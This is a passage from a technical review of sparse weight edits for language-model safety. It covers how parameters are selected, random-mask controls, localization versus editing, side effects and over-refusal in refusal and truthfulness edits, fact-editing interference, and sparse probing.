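The linear model is a closer match if the edit is small. Each output then changes by roughly the gradient times the change in the parameters, so the gradients serve as X. But the conditions for the lasso look hard to meet even then. For an edit to 1% of a 7-billion-parameter model, Wainwright's formula gives a threshold of about 3.2 billion measurements. The formula doesn't strictly apply, since gradients aren't independent Gaussian features, but a safety dataset with a few thousand examples falls far below that threshold. The true entries may also be too small to find if the desired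 behaviour comes from many tiny changes. And if several neurons do similar jobs, their gradients will be correlated, which makes decoys possible.

None of this shows that selection fails in practice. It means that the evidence has to come from experiments.

### Selection tested on known neurons

One such experiment tests a selection method on a behaviour whose neurons are already known. Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) did this with Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*. Earlier research had found 28 neurons in layer 18 that carry out addition, and the model reuses this mechanism for questions about hours, months and weekdays.

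Shilov and colleagues scored each neuron by multiplying its activation by the gradient of the log-probability of the model's top answer. This attribution score estimates how much the neuron influences the answer. They averaged the scores over 256 prompts of each type and took the 40 highest-scoring neurons in the layer. These included 17 of the 28 known neurons for addition, 20 of 26 for hours, 13 of 16 for months and 14 of 15 for weekdays.

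That is far better than chance, since 40 neurons picked at random from the layer's 14,336 would usually include none of the known ones. But the top 40 for weekdays also contained 26 neurons that were not on the list, and an editor without the list could not have told them from the known ones. The list came from another selection method, so the figures measure how well the two methods agree. Knowing the layer in advance also made the test easier.

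The same study suggests that the choice of score matters. Shilov and colleagues grouped neurons that often scored highly on the same prompts. They counted a group as explaining a prediction if removing the group changed the prediction substantially, and if keeping it preserved the prediction when they removed almost all the other MLP neurons in the same layers. In one comparison, groups built with the attribution score explained predictions on 9.9% of test prompts, compared with 2.9% after the researchers shuffled neurons between groups. Groups built from activations without gradients did no better than the shuffled ones.

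### Random masks as a control

A selected mask should beat a random mask of the same size, as it easily did in the jailbreak experiment by Qi and colleagues. In other experiments, random masks did surprisingly well.

Xu and Zhang (2024), in *Random Masking Finds Winning Tickets for Parameter Efficient Fine-tuning*, fine-tuned three of Meta's OPT language models on 11 standard language tasks, with 1,000 training examples for each task. They trained randomly chosen weights in the attention layers and froze everything else. The average scores were:

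| Share of parameters trained | 125 million parameters | 1.3 billion | 13 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 62.36 | 70.16 | 75.82 |
| 0.1% (random) | 62.06 | 70.88 | 75.83 |
| 0.01% (random) | 60.59 | 70.34 | 76.06 |
| 0.001% (random) | 57.03 | 66.68 | 75.15 |

In the largest model, 0.001% is about 130,000 parameters, or 130 for each training example, which makes it less surprising that a random mask works. In the smallest model, 0.001% is only about 1,250 parameters, and the score drops. Random masks also did worse with larger training sets. On a reading-comprehension task with about 27,000 examples, the 1.3-billion-parameter model scored 81.2 when all its parameters were trained and 72.2 when a random 0.001% were. Random masks seem to be good enough when the task is undemanding, which may or may not be true of refusal.

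Xu and Zhang also explain why earlier studies tended to find random masks weak. When training changes only a few parameters, each has to move further, which requires a much higher learning rate. For one task on Llama-2-7B, the best rate was 0.000001 for full training and 0.05 for a random 0.001% of parameters, which is 50,000 times higher. At the usual rate, the parameters in a random mask would barely have moved. Unless Qi and colleagues tuned the rate separately for each mask, some of the gap they found could come from undertraining.

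The shape of the mask matters as well. Xu and Zhang got worse results from training whole columns of the weight matrices than from training the same number of scattered weights. A fair control for an edit to whole neurons is therefore an edit to randomly chosen whole neurons.

Habbati, Merlo and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Concentration, Not Weight Saliency, Explains Representation-Level Class Unlearning*, studied SalUn, an unlearning method that makes an image classifier forget one class of images, such as cats. SalUn trains the classifier to give wrong labels to images of that class, but uses a mask to change only the weights with the largest gradients. Habbati and colleagues compared this mask with a random mask of the same size, a mask based on a different importance score, and no mask, keeping the training objective, learning rate and schedule the same.

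All four versions stopped the classifier from naming the forgotten class. To test whether information about the class remained, the researchers averaged the classifier's internal activations over five images of the class, then checked whether other images of that class were closer to this average than to the other classes' averages. On CIFAR-10, a dataset with ten classes, this recovered the class for 93.2% of images with SalUn's mask, 93.9% with the random mask, 93.4% with the other importance score and 93.6% with no mask, compared with 41.5% for a classifier retrained without the class. The differences between the masks were statistically equivalent to zero, within a preset margin of five percentage points.

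The paper's explanation is that about 92% of the gradient's energy (the sum of its squared entries) was already in the later layers, so every mask made most of its changes there. A further experiment froze the last block of layers and the output layer, which forced the edit into earlier parts of the network. Accuracy on the class still fell to between 0% and 4%. Editing very different sets of parameters could therefore make the classifier stop naming the class.

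This is good evidence that SalUn's selection rule added little in that setting, but the setting is narrow. The network was ResNet-18, a small image classifier, and the main masks allowed half of its weights to change. A random mask of that size includes about half of any set of important weights, whereas a random 1% mask misses nearly all of them. Habbati and colleagues also tried masks covering 10% of the weights, on three classes, and again found little difference on CIFAR-10. They did not test language models.

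### Locating a behaviour and choosing where to edit

Researchers often find where a model seems to store something, edit that place, and take a successful edit as proof that they found the right place. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* tested this reasoning on 652 facts that the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J knew.

The study used causal tracing to locate each fact. This method adds noise to the name in a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in the city of", so that the model no longer predicts "Seattle". It then restores the original activations in a few neighbouring layers. If the model predicts "Seattle" again, those layers carried information about the fact. The study then used ROME, the fact-rewriting method described earlier, to replace each fact with a false one, editing one layer at a time. If location mattered, edits should have worked best in the layers where tracing found the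 fact.

They did not. At layer 6, ROME's default, the correlation between tracing and success was −0.13. Across all layers tested, the choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%. Much of the 94.7% probably reflects the last layer, because average success was above 96% at every other layer, which left little variation for tracing to explain. But the result also held for other measures of success and other editing methods. When the goal was to erase or strengthen a fact, or force the right answer from a noisy prompt, tracing explained at most another 3.2% of the variation.

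The paper's suggested explanation is that "many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do". An edit at one layer can override information that the model adds at another. Causal tracing may still correctly identify which layers carry the fact, but this doesn't establish which layers an editor can use to change it. The experiments covered short factual statements and two models, so other kinds of behaviour may differ.

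Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, found the same thing for truthfulness, a broader behaviour. They used Alpaca-7B, which has 1,024 attention heads, and started from an existing method that picks the 16 heads whose activations best separate true answers from false ones and adds a fixed vector to each head's output. The selected heads initially looked special because adding vectors there made answers more truthful, while the same procedure on 16 random heads often had no noticeable effect.

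Wang and Veitch suspected that the procedure for making the vectors worked poorly, and worse for some heads than for others. They instead trained edits to make true answers more likely than false ones. With these edits, changing a random set of 16 heads often worked as well as changing the selected ones, and nearly as well as changing all the heads. When they edited 24 random heads one at a time, five worked about as well as the edit to all the heads, and none of the five had stood out in the original selection.

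If one head in five works, around 200 heads in the full model could each make it more truthful. The sample is small, though, and the edits were less confined than "one head" suggests. Each edit acted through a single head, but its strength could depend on the activations of all 32 heads in the layer. Even so, it is hard to argue from these results that truthfulness belongs to any one of the successful heads.

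In sparse safety edits, a selected set of parameters can outperform a random set because the editing method suits it better, even if the behaviour is not located in those parameters. How informative a random control is therefore depends on how much effort went into making the random edit work.

### A sufficient support may not be the mechanism

A successful edit shows that changing the selected parameters, and nothing else, is enough to produce the desired behaviour. It does not show that those parameters are the mechanism, meaning that the model relies on them for that behaviour. To show that, researchers have to disable the parameters and see whether the behaviour disappears.

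Redundancy complicates this second test. Shilov and colleagues found six neurons, spread over six layers, that together make Llama-3.1-8B favour words starting with a vowel after "an". They measured the effect of removing neurons by KL divergence, which is zero if the model's predictions stay the same and grows as they change. With almost all the other MLP neurons in those layers switched off, removing all six gave a divergence of 4.56, but removing any one gave between 0.06 and 0.07, almost the same as removing none.

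The most influential of the six neurons gave a divergence of 0.68 when it was the only one kept, so it could perform most of the group's function by itself. A pair of other neurons did better, at about 0.2. Someone removing the neurons one at a time would have concluded that none of the six mattered, while a search for a small sufficient set could have found several, with no reason to call any of them the true one. In another group, by contrast, which copies names from earlier in the text, removing one neuron raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

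The distinction matters more for some claims than for others. An edit might be specific as long as changing its support is enough to change the behaviour and the support has few other functions, even if the model originally produced the behaviour elsewhere. Unlearning requires more, because some of the capability can remain in a mechanism outside the support. An auditor who uses a sparse edit to locate the model's safety behaviour is assuming that the support is the mechanism that produces it.

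### Stability selection

An editor can also check whether a selection depends on chance patterns in the data. *Stability Selection* (Meinshausen and Bühlmann, 2008) proposes a general procedure that runs the selection method on many random halves of the data and keeps only the variables picked in at least a share π of the runs.

One test used data about a bacterium that produces vitamin B2, with 4,088 genes measured in just 115 samples. The measurements of all but six genes were shuffled, so only those six could have a real connection to vitamin production. The lasso, with its penalty set by the usual method for getting good predictions, selected 14 of the shuffled genes. When genes were instead ranked by how often the lasso selected them across random halves of the data, the top four were all unshuffled. A randomised lasso, which also varies the penalty on each gene from run to run, ranked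 all six unshuffled genes above every shuffled one.

Meinshausen and Bühlmann also derived a limit on mistakes. If the method picks q of the p variables on average, the expected number of false ones in the final set is at most

q² / ((2π − 1) p)

If a method picks an average of 100 out of 10,000 parameters per run, and the editor keeps those picked in at least 90% of runs, the expected number of false picks is at most 1.25. For a mask covering 1% of a 7-billion-parameter model, the same cut-off gives a limit of 875,000, or 1.25% of the mask. *Cluster Stability Selection* (2022) describes a later version of stability selection, by Shah and Samworth, that uses both halves of each random split and has stronger guarantees. *On the Selection Stability of Stability Selection and Its Applications* (2024) measures the stability of the whole selected set, whereas the original method assesses each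 variable separately.

The check works less well when several supports suffice. If two neurons are interchangeable and the method picks one or the other at random, each appears in about half the runs and both miss a 90% cut-off. Meinshausen and Bühlmann suggest counting how often at least one member of a related group appears instead. A wrong feature can also pass the check. In the three-feature example, the lasso picks the decoy because of its correlations, not noise, so with enough data it would pick the decoy in nearly every run. The randomised lasso can help, because the decoy drops out whenever its own penalty happens to be high enough. Meinshausen and Bühlmann proved that it can find the right support in some cases where the ordinary lasso cannot.

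The limit on false picks also assumes that the method treats all irrelevant variables alike, which is unlikely in a neural network. In the image classifier that Habbati and colleagues studied, gradients were largest in the later layers both for the class to forget and for the classes to keep. A gradient-based method would therefore keep picking late-layer weights, whatever the target. An editor can detect this by comparing masks for unrelated targets. Habbati and colleagues measured the overlap between two masks as the number of weights in both divided by the number in either. Two masks that each cover half the weights would have an overlap of 0.333 by chance. On CIFAR-10, the mask for one class had an average overlap of 0.397 with the masks for other classes and 0.395 with a mask computed from the images the classifier was meant to remember.

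## Whether sparse edits do less unintended damage

A sparse edit changes only a small share of a model's parameters, but it may still affect many of the model's abilities. Changing a few weights that many tasks rely on could do more harm than changing millions of unimportant ones. Only experiments can show whether sparse edits do less unintended damage, and the results depend heavily on what researchers measure and which edit they use for comparison.

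### Measuring unintended damage

Researchers usually measure the intended effect of a refusal edit by the share of harmful requests the model refuses, often after an attacker's tool has rewritten the requests as jailbreaks. Sun and colleagues used two such tools to test Steer2Edit, which edits selected attention heads and neurons. To measure damage, they averaged the model's accuracy on tests of school mathematics, programming and common sense, and called the result "utility".

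General tests like these can miss damage close to the target. A model trained to refuse questions about nerve agents may still be good at mathematics but also refuse questions about garden pesticides. Refusing harmless requests is called over-refusal, and it needs its own test. OR-Bench-Hard-1K, for example, contains about 1,000 harmless requests that safety-trained models often refuse because they look risky.

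A fair comparison of side effects also requires equally strong edits, because an edit that does nothing has none. Sun and colleagues tried using AlphaEdit, a method designed for rewriting facts, to make Llama-2-7B-Chat refuse more jailbreaks. AlphaEdit changed a single MLP layer, and only in ways that should barely affect harmless prompts. Utility fell only slightly, from 35.5% to 35.0%, but refusal rose just from 49.9% to 50.3%.

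### A sparse edit and its dense version

Sun and colleagues also made a dense version of Steer2Edit. They removed the L1 part of the elastic-net penalty (α = 0), so that every head and neuron with a nonzero score changes. They compared both versions with the hard cut-off described earlier. Each cell below gives the target score followed by utility, both in percent:

| Model and target | Sparse (elastic net) | Sparse (hard cut-off) | Dense |
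|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, refusal | 88.2 / 28.0 | 41.3 / 18.6 | 0.05 / 6.3 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct, refusal | 73.2 / 40.2 | 59.9 / 45.6 | 0 / 0 |
| Gemma-2-2B, truthfulness | 57.0 / 44.4 | 58.0 / 26.5 | 58.0 / 45.1 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, truthfulness | 53.1 / 62.7 | 51.3 / 58.2 | 58.0 / 0 |

On Llama-2, the sparse edit raised refusal from 49.9% to 88.2%, while the dense edit lowered it to almost nothing. The dense edit seems to have broken the model, since accuracy on the common-sense test fell to 3.6%, below the 20% expected from guessing among the five options. A model that writes nonsense gets a low refusal score because it isn't refusing, so the low score probably doesn't mean that the dense edit made the model more willing to help attackers.

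The truthfulness test has the opposite problem. It counts a model as truthful on a question if the model gives the true answer a higher probability than a false one, so even a broken model can pass some questions by chance. The dense edit to Llama-3 scored zero on every utility test but had the highest truthfulness score of the three edits to that model.

Gemma is the exception. Its dense edit did slightly better than the sparse one on both measures, so a dense edit doesn't always ruin a model. The truthfulness score may be unreliable, though, because it was 57.95%, exactly the same as for the broken Llama-3.

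### Was the dense version fairly tuned?

The formula for Steer2Edit suggests a reason for the collapse that has little to do with sparsity. With α = 0, the strength of each component becomes

λ = g / ρ

where g is the component's score and ρ is the overall penalty. Suppose ρ is 0.2. A component with a score of 0.30 gets a strength of 1.5 in the dense version, compared with 3.5 in a sparse version with α = 0.8. A component with a score of 0.02 gets 0.1 in the dense version and nothing in the sparse one. That is a small change, but Llama-2-7B has 1,024 attention heads and about 350,000 MLP neurons.

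These small changes also add up. The edit shifts a component's output along the refusal direction by λ(k · h), where h is the input and k is the input direction that triggers the edit. On the component's average input, k · h and λ both have the same sign as g, so their product is never negative and the shifts don't cancel. Each edit either strengthens a component that favours refusal or weakens one that opposes it. A dense edit can therefore push the model much further towards refusal than a sparse edit with the same ρ.

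A dense edit would need a larger ρ to bring its total push down to that of the sparse edit. Sun and colleagues say they changed one part of their method at a time and held the others constant, and they don't report a separate search for a good ρ for the dense version. Their main search went no lower than α = 0.1 in its first stage and 0.05 in its second, so it never included a fully dense edit.

The edits for shortening a model's reasoning fit this explanation. The best edit for Qwen3-4B-Thinking already had a low α and changed many neurons. Setting α to zero still cut average accuracy from 79.0% to 17.6% and lengthened the reasoning from about 3,500 tokens to 22,500. The newly edited components all had low scores, and the others changed somewhat more than before. The collapse could come from too much total strength or from editing low-scoring components that do other jobs. Running the dense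 edit at several values of ρ would help separate these two causes.

Editing few components is not enough to protect a model. On Llama-2, the hard cut-off changed as many components as the successful edit but left the model worse than the original on both refusal and utility.

### What the sparse edit cost

The successful edit to Llama-2 also reduced the model's utility by about a fifth, from 35.5% to 28.0%. Accuracy fell on all three tests that contribute to this score, from 54.2% to 45.0% on common sense, from 28.3% to 20.1% on programming and from 24.1% to 18.9% on mathematics.

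The damage varied widely between models. In the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama-2, refusal rose from 66.6% to 97.0%, but utility fell from 51.8% to 35.7% and mathematics accuracy almost halved. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that handles both images and text, refusal rose from 73.9% to 98.2% and utility on text-only tests fell by only 0.6 points. A less sparse edit to the same model (α = 0.3 instead of 0.5, with a slightly higher penalty on MLP edits) gave 97.1% refusal and almost identical utility.

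The over-refusal results are more encouraging. The original Llama-2 refused 60.1% of the harmless requests in OR-Bench-Hard-1K, and the edited model refused 66.4%. Steering, which changes activations instead of weights, gave a similar over-refusal rate of 65.8% at one strength, but the steered model refused only 60.5% of jailbreaks, while the edited model refused 88.1%. At a higher strength, steering raised jailbreak refusal to 80.1% and over-refusal to 76.0%.

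This comparison matches the two methods on one side of the trade-off, and Steer2Edit clearly does better. But it doesn't show that a sparse weight edit causes less over-refusal than a dense one.

Sun and colleagues also compared Steer2Edit with full fine-tuning, which made the models refuse more jailbreaks but often caused over-refusal and a sharp loss of utility, especially in Mistral. The training data could explain much of this. The fine-tuned models saw only examples of refusals, so little in their training would have kept them answering harmless requests. The Steer2Edit calculation used both refusals of harmful requests and helpful answers to harmless ones.

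### Tuning 1% of the weights

The safety tuning method from Qi and colleagues comes closer to comparing sparse and full edits of equal strength. Training 1% of the weights in a base Llama3-8B reduced the success of jailbreaks almost as much as training all of them, so any difference in side effects would help show whether sparse edits do less unintended damage.

Qi and colleagues report that their method cuts attack success by over 50% in 100 training steps while preserving the model's original performance. This comparison with the unedited model shows that a 1% edit can be specific, but its advantage over full training depends on how much performance full training would have lost with the same data and number of steps.

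Their method for protecting safety while a model learns new tasks, also described earlier, kept the loss of safety within 1% after 1,000 training steps. In that setting, the editor knows exactly which ability to protect and can measure which weights affect it. A safety edit is harder because it should leave every other ability intact, and no score can cover them all.

### Editing safety neurons in eight languages

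*Multilingual Safety Alignment Via Sparse Weight Editing*, which transfers refusal from English to other languages, tests its edit on a wider range of prompts. The method picks neurons that respond much more strongly to harmful requests than to harmless ones, then calculates a change Δ to their input weights by minimising

‖X(harmful)Δ − D‖² + γ‖X(harmless)Δ‖² + λ‖Δ‖²

The first term moves the neurons' response to a harmful request towards their response to the same request in English, and D is the gap between the two responses. The second term penalises any change in their response to harmless requests, and the third penalises large edits. A separate limit keeps the rank of Δ low.

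The test set contained 313 harmful requests in each of eight languages. A second model judged the answers, and the number it flagged as unsafe changed as follows:

| Language | Llama-3.2-1B, before → after | Qwen2.5-7B, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| English | 6 → 0 | 16 → 3 |
| Chinese | 61 → 27 | 12 → 5 |
| Vietnamese | 31 → 4 | 21 → 6 |
| Japanese | 149 → 81 | 39 → 9 |
| Thai | 69 → 30 | 27 → 12 |
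| Indonesian | 104 → 38 | 21 → 6 |
| Bengali | 179 → 144 | 98 → 60 |
| Hebrew | 109 → 115 | 48 → 24 |

The edit helped in every language, except that Hebrew answers became slightly less safe in Llama-3.2-1B and in the 3-billion-parameter version, where unsafe answers rose from 39 to 46.

General ability changed little in most models. In Qwen2.5-7B, accuracy fell from 32.0% to 31.6% on a multilingual mathematics test and from 49.4% to 49.2% on a multilingual knowledge test. Some smaller models lost more. Qwen2.5-3B fell from 47.2% to 44.9% on the knowledge test, and Qwen2-0.5B fell from 7.8% to 5.3% on the mathematics test. Neither test contains harmless requests that merely look dangerous, so they could easily miss over-refusal.

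An ablation on Llama-3.2-1B suggests that the protection for harmless inputs, rather than the choice of neurons, kept the damage low. Removing this protection barely changed the share of unsafe answers, from 17.5% to 17.3%, but lowered mathematics accuracy from 18.4% to 11.0%. The rank limit mattered little, as results were similar for ranks from 4 to 512.

The paper also reports results for MPO, a training method with a different objective. On Qwen2.5-7B, MPO reduced the total number of unsafe answers from 282 to 84, compared with 125 for the sparse edit. It raised mathematics accuracy to 38.4% but lowered knowledge accuracy to 47.2%. MPO differs from the sparse edit in both objective and data, so it is a poor substitute for a matched dense edit. Still, the results show that a method not restricted to safety neurons can reduce unsafe answers further and even improve another skill.

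### Removing a concept from an image generator

In *SPARE*, Mola, Pereira and colleagues (2026) tested unlearning in Stable Diffusion, a model that generates images from text. Their method trains a LoRA update, multiplies it by a mask, and teaches the model to draw a replacement whenever a prompt names the unwanted concept. For example, a prompt for a Van Gogh painting might produce an image in another style. The mask keeps the weights with the largest gradients on images of the unwanted concept, much like the SalUn mask discussed earlier.

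Although the method includes a sparse mask, its main benchmark results came from a version with no sparsity at all. Mola and colleagues then tested a version that froze half the weights, on ten artistic styles and ten types of object. The table gives the share of images in which the model left out the unwanted concept, and its accuracy on concepts it was supposed to keep:

| | Styles, no sparsity | Styles, 50% sparse | Objects, no sparsity | Objects, 50% sparse |
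|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unwanted concept absent | 99.96% | 100.00% | 98.55% | 95.20% |
| Other concepts of the same kind | 99.45% | 98.04% | 97.88% | 94.69% |
| Concepts of the other kind | 98.16% | 95.32% | 99.82% | 98.44% |

If sparsity protected other concepts, the sparse version should have scored higher in the last two rows, but it scored slightly lower in all four cases. The sparse version also trained for only 500 steps instead of 1,500, and the results without sparsity cover more concepts. The shorter training could explain the lower scores, so the experiment doesn't support a benefit from sparsity, but it doesn't rule one out either.

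Mola and colleagues suggest that the mask matters more when an editor has few examples of what the model should keep. With plenty of examples, training can correct damage to other concepts directly. This is plausible and would also explain why the penalty on harmless inputs was so important in the multilingual experiment. Both methods protect other abilities by training on examples of them, so sparsity could be most useful for protecting abilities that nobody thought to include.

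### A written patch and a trained adapter

In *Writing Weights or Training Them?*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared the weight-space programming patch described earlier with LoRA adapters trained on two spatial tasks, and found a striking difference in side effects. The patch had improved the mathematics of the small model Qwen3.5-0.8B by stopping it from looping endlessly in its reasoning.

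One task asks whether a landmark is ahead of, behind, left or right of an observer. The other, StepGame, asks for the relative position of two objects from a chain of clues. The adapters learned from worked solutions to both tasks. To look for side effects, the researchers then asked which of two points is closer to a third, first on a map and then with the same numbers presented as product prices and weights. The average numbers of correct answers were:

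| Model | Landmark (of 128) | StepGame (of 200) | Map distance (of 128) | Product distance (of 128) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.0 | 38.3 | 13 | 17 |
| Patch | 28.3 | 67.3 | 120.3 | 118.0 |
| Rank-1 adapter | 128.0 | 197.7 | 0 to 2 | 0 to 2 |
| Rank-16 adapter | 127.7 | 189.0 | 0 | 0 |

The adapters in the table started from the patched model, which had answered the distance questions almost perfectly. Training then led it to answer them as if they were StepGame problems, with answers such as "upper-right" when the question called for B or C. Yang and colleagues point out that the distance skill may have been suppressed rather than destroyed.

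The patch looks far more specific, but it also did much less. Its landmark score of 28.3 was below the 32 that a model would get by always giving the same answer. When the researchers turned off the original model's separate thinking mode and had it reason in its visible answer, it got 123.0 and 114.7 of the distance questions right without any patch. The patch therefore seems to have let the model finish calculations it could already do, while the adapters taught it a new procedure. Five attempts to extend the patch with more weight edits did not improve it, so no written edit matched the adapters on the target tasks.

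The number of trained parameters doesn't explain the damage either. The rank-1 adapter had 676,416 trainable parameters, one-sixteenth as many as the rank-16 adapter, but distance reasoning collapsed with both. Both adapters were low-rank but not sparse.

Training data again had a large effect. An adapter trained only on the landmark task got every landmark question right but just 12 of 200 StepGame questions, because it applied the landmark procedure to them. Training on both tasks fixed this. Adding some distance questions might have prevented the other collapse, and Yang and colleagues propose this as the next experiment.

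### A closer match, from fact editing

The best-controlled evidence in favour of sparsity comes from editing facts, not safety behaviour. *Capacity Allocation at the Source* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2026) introduces Sparse Target Optimization (STO), which adds an L1 penalty to MEMIT, a method for rewriting thousands of facts at once. The paper is by a different group from the one behind *Distance Is Not Enough*.

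For each fact, MEMIT first finds the activations that would make the model give the new answer. The difference between these and the current activations is the residual, r. MEMIT then changes the weights so that the relevant prompt produces that difference. For a single fact, the edit has the form

Δ = r vᵀ

where v depends on the prompt and on the inputs that MEMIT tries to leave undisturbed. Each entry of r controls one row of the weight matrix, so a zero in r leaves a whole row unchanged. MEMIT already penalises the squared length of r, which keeps the edit small. STO adds the L1 penalty, which pushes the less useful entries towards zero, and leaves the editing layers and the later calculation as they were.

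Chen and colleagues rewrote 2,000 facts in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with MEMIT and with STO, which makes sparser edits. The edited model gave 99.9% of the new facts exactly with STO and 92.3% with MEMIT. On unrelated prompts, its most likely next token matched the original model's 70.0% of the time with STO and 41.9% with MEMIT. Because STO also had the stronger effect on the target facts, a weaker edit can't explain why it did less damage.

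An L1 penalty also reduces the total size of r, so a smaller edit could still be part of the explanation. Chen and colleagues found that the largest entries averaged about 100.4% of their original size, while the small ones shrank much more. They also report that strengthening MEMIT's existing penalty on size made performance worse. Both findings suggest that concentrating the change helped, apart from any effect of making it smaller.

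### Why two sparse edits can still collide

STO rests on the idea that sparse edits are less likely to interfere with each other. For two facts a and b, multiplying the matching entries of their edits and adding up the results gives a measure of interference:

⟨Δa, Δb⟩ = (ra · rb)(va · vb)

If this number is large and positive, the edits reinforce each other and disturb the model more. If it is large and negative, they partly cancel. The number is zero if ra and rb share no nonzero coordinates.

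Chen and colleagues prove a lower limit on how often that happens. Let q(t) be the probability that both residuals use coordinate t. Adding up q(t) over all coordinates gives the expected number of shared coordinates, and

P(ra · rb = 0) ≥ 1 − Σ q(t)

The residuals can interfere only if they share at least one coordinate. The number of shared coordinates is a whole number, so the chance that it is at least one cannot be greater than its average.

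Suppose that two residuals have 4,000 coordinates each, and that each residual uses any given coordinate with a probability of 1%, independently of the other. Each then uses about 40 coordinates, and the two share 0.4 on average, so the theorem guarantees at least a 60% chance of no interference. If the probability is 5% instead, they share 10 on average and the theorem gives no guarantee.

Even very sparse edits can overlap if they favour the same coordinates. Suppose each edit still uses about 40 coordinates, but both draw them from the same 200. The expected overlap rises to 8, and the chance of having none in common falls to about 0.03%. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a smaller support doesn't necessarily reduce overlap.

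Safety edits could easily have this problem. Methods that pick weights by their gradients may repeatedly select the same part of a network, as Habbati and colleagues found when they compared masks for different image classes. Two edits for different hazards might then interfere with each other by changing the same weights, and a safety edit might disturb an earlier edit unrelated to safety.

When there are many edits, they overlap even if they don't favour the same coordinates. If 2,000 edits each use 40 of 4,000 coordinates, the average coordinate belongs to 20 edits. Chen and colleagues found that the L1 penalty reduced the average size of ra · rb from 541 to 251, so nearly half of this interference remained. The penalty also made many values close to zero rather than exactly zero, so the theorem describes an idealised version of the method. After Chen and colleagues rewrote 10,000 facts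 in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the most likely next token stayed the same for 19.7% of unrelated prompts with STO and 8.2% with MEMIT.

Two edits that change different weights aren't necessarily independent. Later layers combine the outputs of many weights, so both edits can still affect the same answer.

### When an edit is too sparse

Tightening the limit eventually weakens the intended effect. Chen and colleagues varied the L1 penalty while rewriting 2,000 facts from the CounterFact dataset in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct:

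| L1 penalty (× 0.0001) | Correct on the original prompt | Correct on rephrased prompts | Same top token on unrelated prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92.3% | 70.4% | 41.9% |
| 3 | 99.9% | 71.7% | 70.0% |
| 6 | 99.4% | 66.5% | 78.7% |
| 9 | 98.3% | 62.0% | 82.8% |

The smallest penalty improved every score. Larger penalties protected unrelated prompts better but made the model less accurate on rephrased prompts about the new facts. Testing only the original prompts would have missed most of this loss. The best setting also depended on the data. On a second dataset, accuracy on rephrased prompts kept rising with the penalty, from 73.5% without it to 92.3% at the largest setting. For a safety edit, poor results on rephrased prompts would mean the model refuses the wording used in training but answers the same request in other words.

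An exploratory test from August 2026 shows a similar problem with a repair that is too narrow. It used a version of Qwen2.5-7B that had been fine-tuned to give bad medical advice. Before any repair, 3 of its 36 answers were safe, compared with 30 for the original model. Removing a single direction from the activations raised the number to only 10. Copying in the activations of 17 attention heads from the original model, as both models processed the same question, raised it to 27. Accuracy on an elementary science test stayed at 100% with both repairs, so the narrower one had no advantage there.

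In a Llama model with the same fault, the search for heads first stopped at five components because it rejected any addition that lowered a science score by more than a strict limit. The resulting repair had little effect. With a looser limit, the search selected 14 components, and safe answers rose from 3 to 19 out of 30 with no loss of science accuracy.

These repairs changed activations, not weights, and the test used one random seed and a language model as the judge. The 17 heads also received fresh activations from a healthy model for every question, which contain much more information than a single fixed direction. The number of components is therefore only one possible reason the broader repair worked better.

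## What sparse probes and few-neuron interventions show

The case for a sparse safety edit is strongest when the target behaviour depends on few neurons. Researchers look for such neurons with sparse probes, which test whether a concept can be detected from the activations of a few neurons, and with few-neuron interventions, which test whether changing those activations changes the model's output. Both methods can suggest where to make a sparse edit, but they aren't sparse edits themselves because they leave the weights unchanged.

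### Probing with k neurons

A probe is a simple classifier that uses a model's activations to detect some property of the text, such as whether it is in French. A k-sparse probe may use at most k neurons. If aᵢ is the activation of neuron i, the probe calculates

score = b + Σ wᵢaᵢ

where the sum covers only the k chosen neurons, and answers "yes" if the score is positive. Training sets the weights w and the constant b. Researchers repeat this for several values of k and plot accuracy against k.

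Suppose that half of a set of texts are in French. In model A, one neuron's average activation is four standard deviations higher on French text, and no other neuron responds to French. In model B, 16 neurons each have an average that is one standard deviation higher, with independent noise. Adding up k of these neurons multiplies the gap between the averages by k but the noise only by √k, so the gap grows to √k standard deviations. With bell-curve noise and the best threshold, the accuracies are:

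| Neurons used (k) | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97.7% | 69.1% |
| 4 | 97.7% | 84.1% |
| 16 | 97.7% | 97.7% |

A probe that uses every neuron would detect French equally well in both models, so only the curve shows that the information is concentrated in one place in model A.

### Superposition

A neuron that reveals one concept may also respond to others. One reason is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has dimensions. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) points out that concepts cannot each have their own neuron if there are more concepts than neurons, and gives the example of storing three colours in two dimensions.

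One way to do this is to give red, green and blue directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart. If only red is present, with a strength of 1, measuring along the three directions gives 1 for red and −0.5 for green and blue. Setting negative values to zero recovers the right answer. If red and green are both present at that strength, the measurements are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so the colours are right but their strengths are halved. If all three are present, they cancel out. So the scheme works well only if the concepts rarely occur together.

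*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) showed that small trained networks store features this way, sometimes in triangles like this one, but said it was very unclear how far the results carry over to real networks. A neuron can also respond to several concepts without superposition. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that two concepts whose directions are at right angles, and so don't overlap, can still activate the same neurons if those directions don't line up with the neurons.

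When several concepts share a neuron, changing it to affect one concept may disturb all the others.

### From "social security" to French

*Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023), the founding study of sparse probing in large language models, probed for over 100 features in ten categories, including languages, parts of speech and facts about people. The researchers used seven models from the open Pythia family, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and varied k, the number of neurons each probe could use, from 256 down to 1. To choose the neurons, they first kept those whose average activation differed most between texts with and without the feature. They then either retrained the probe repeatedly with fewer neurons or, for small k, used an algorithm that provably finds the best set among those left.

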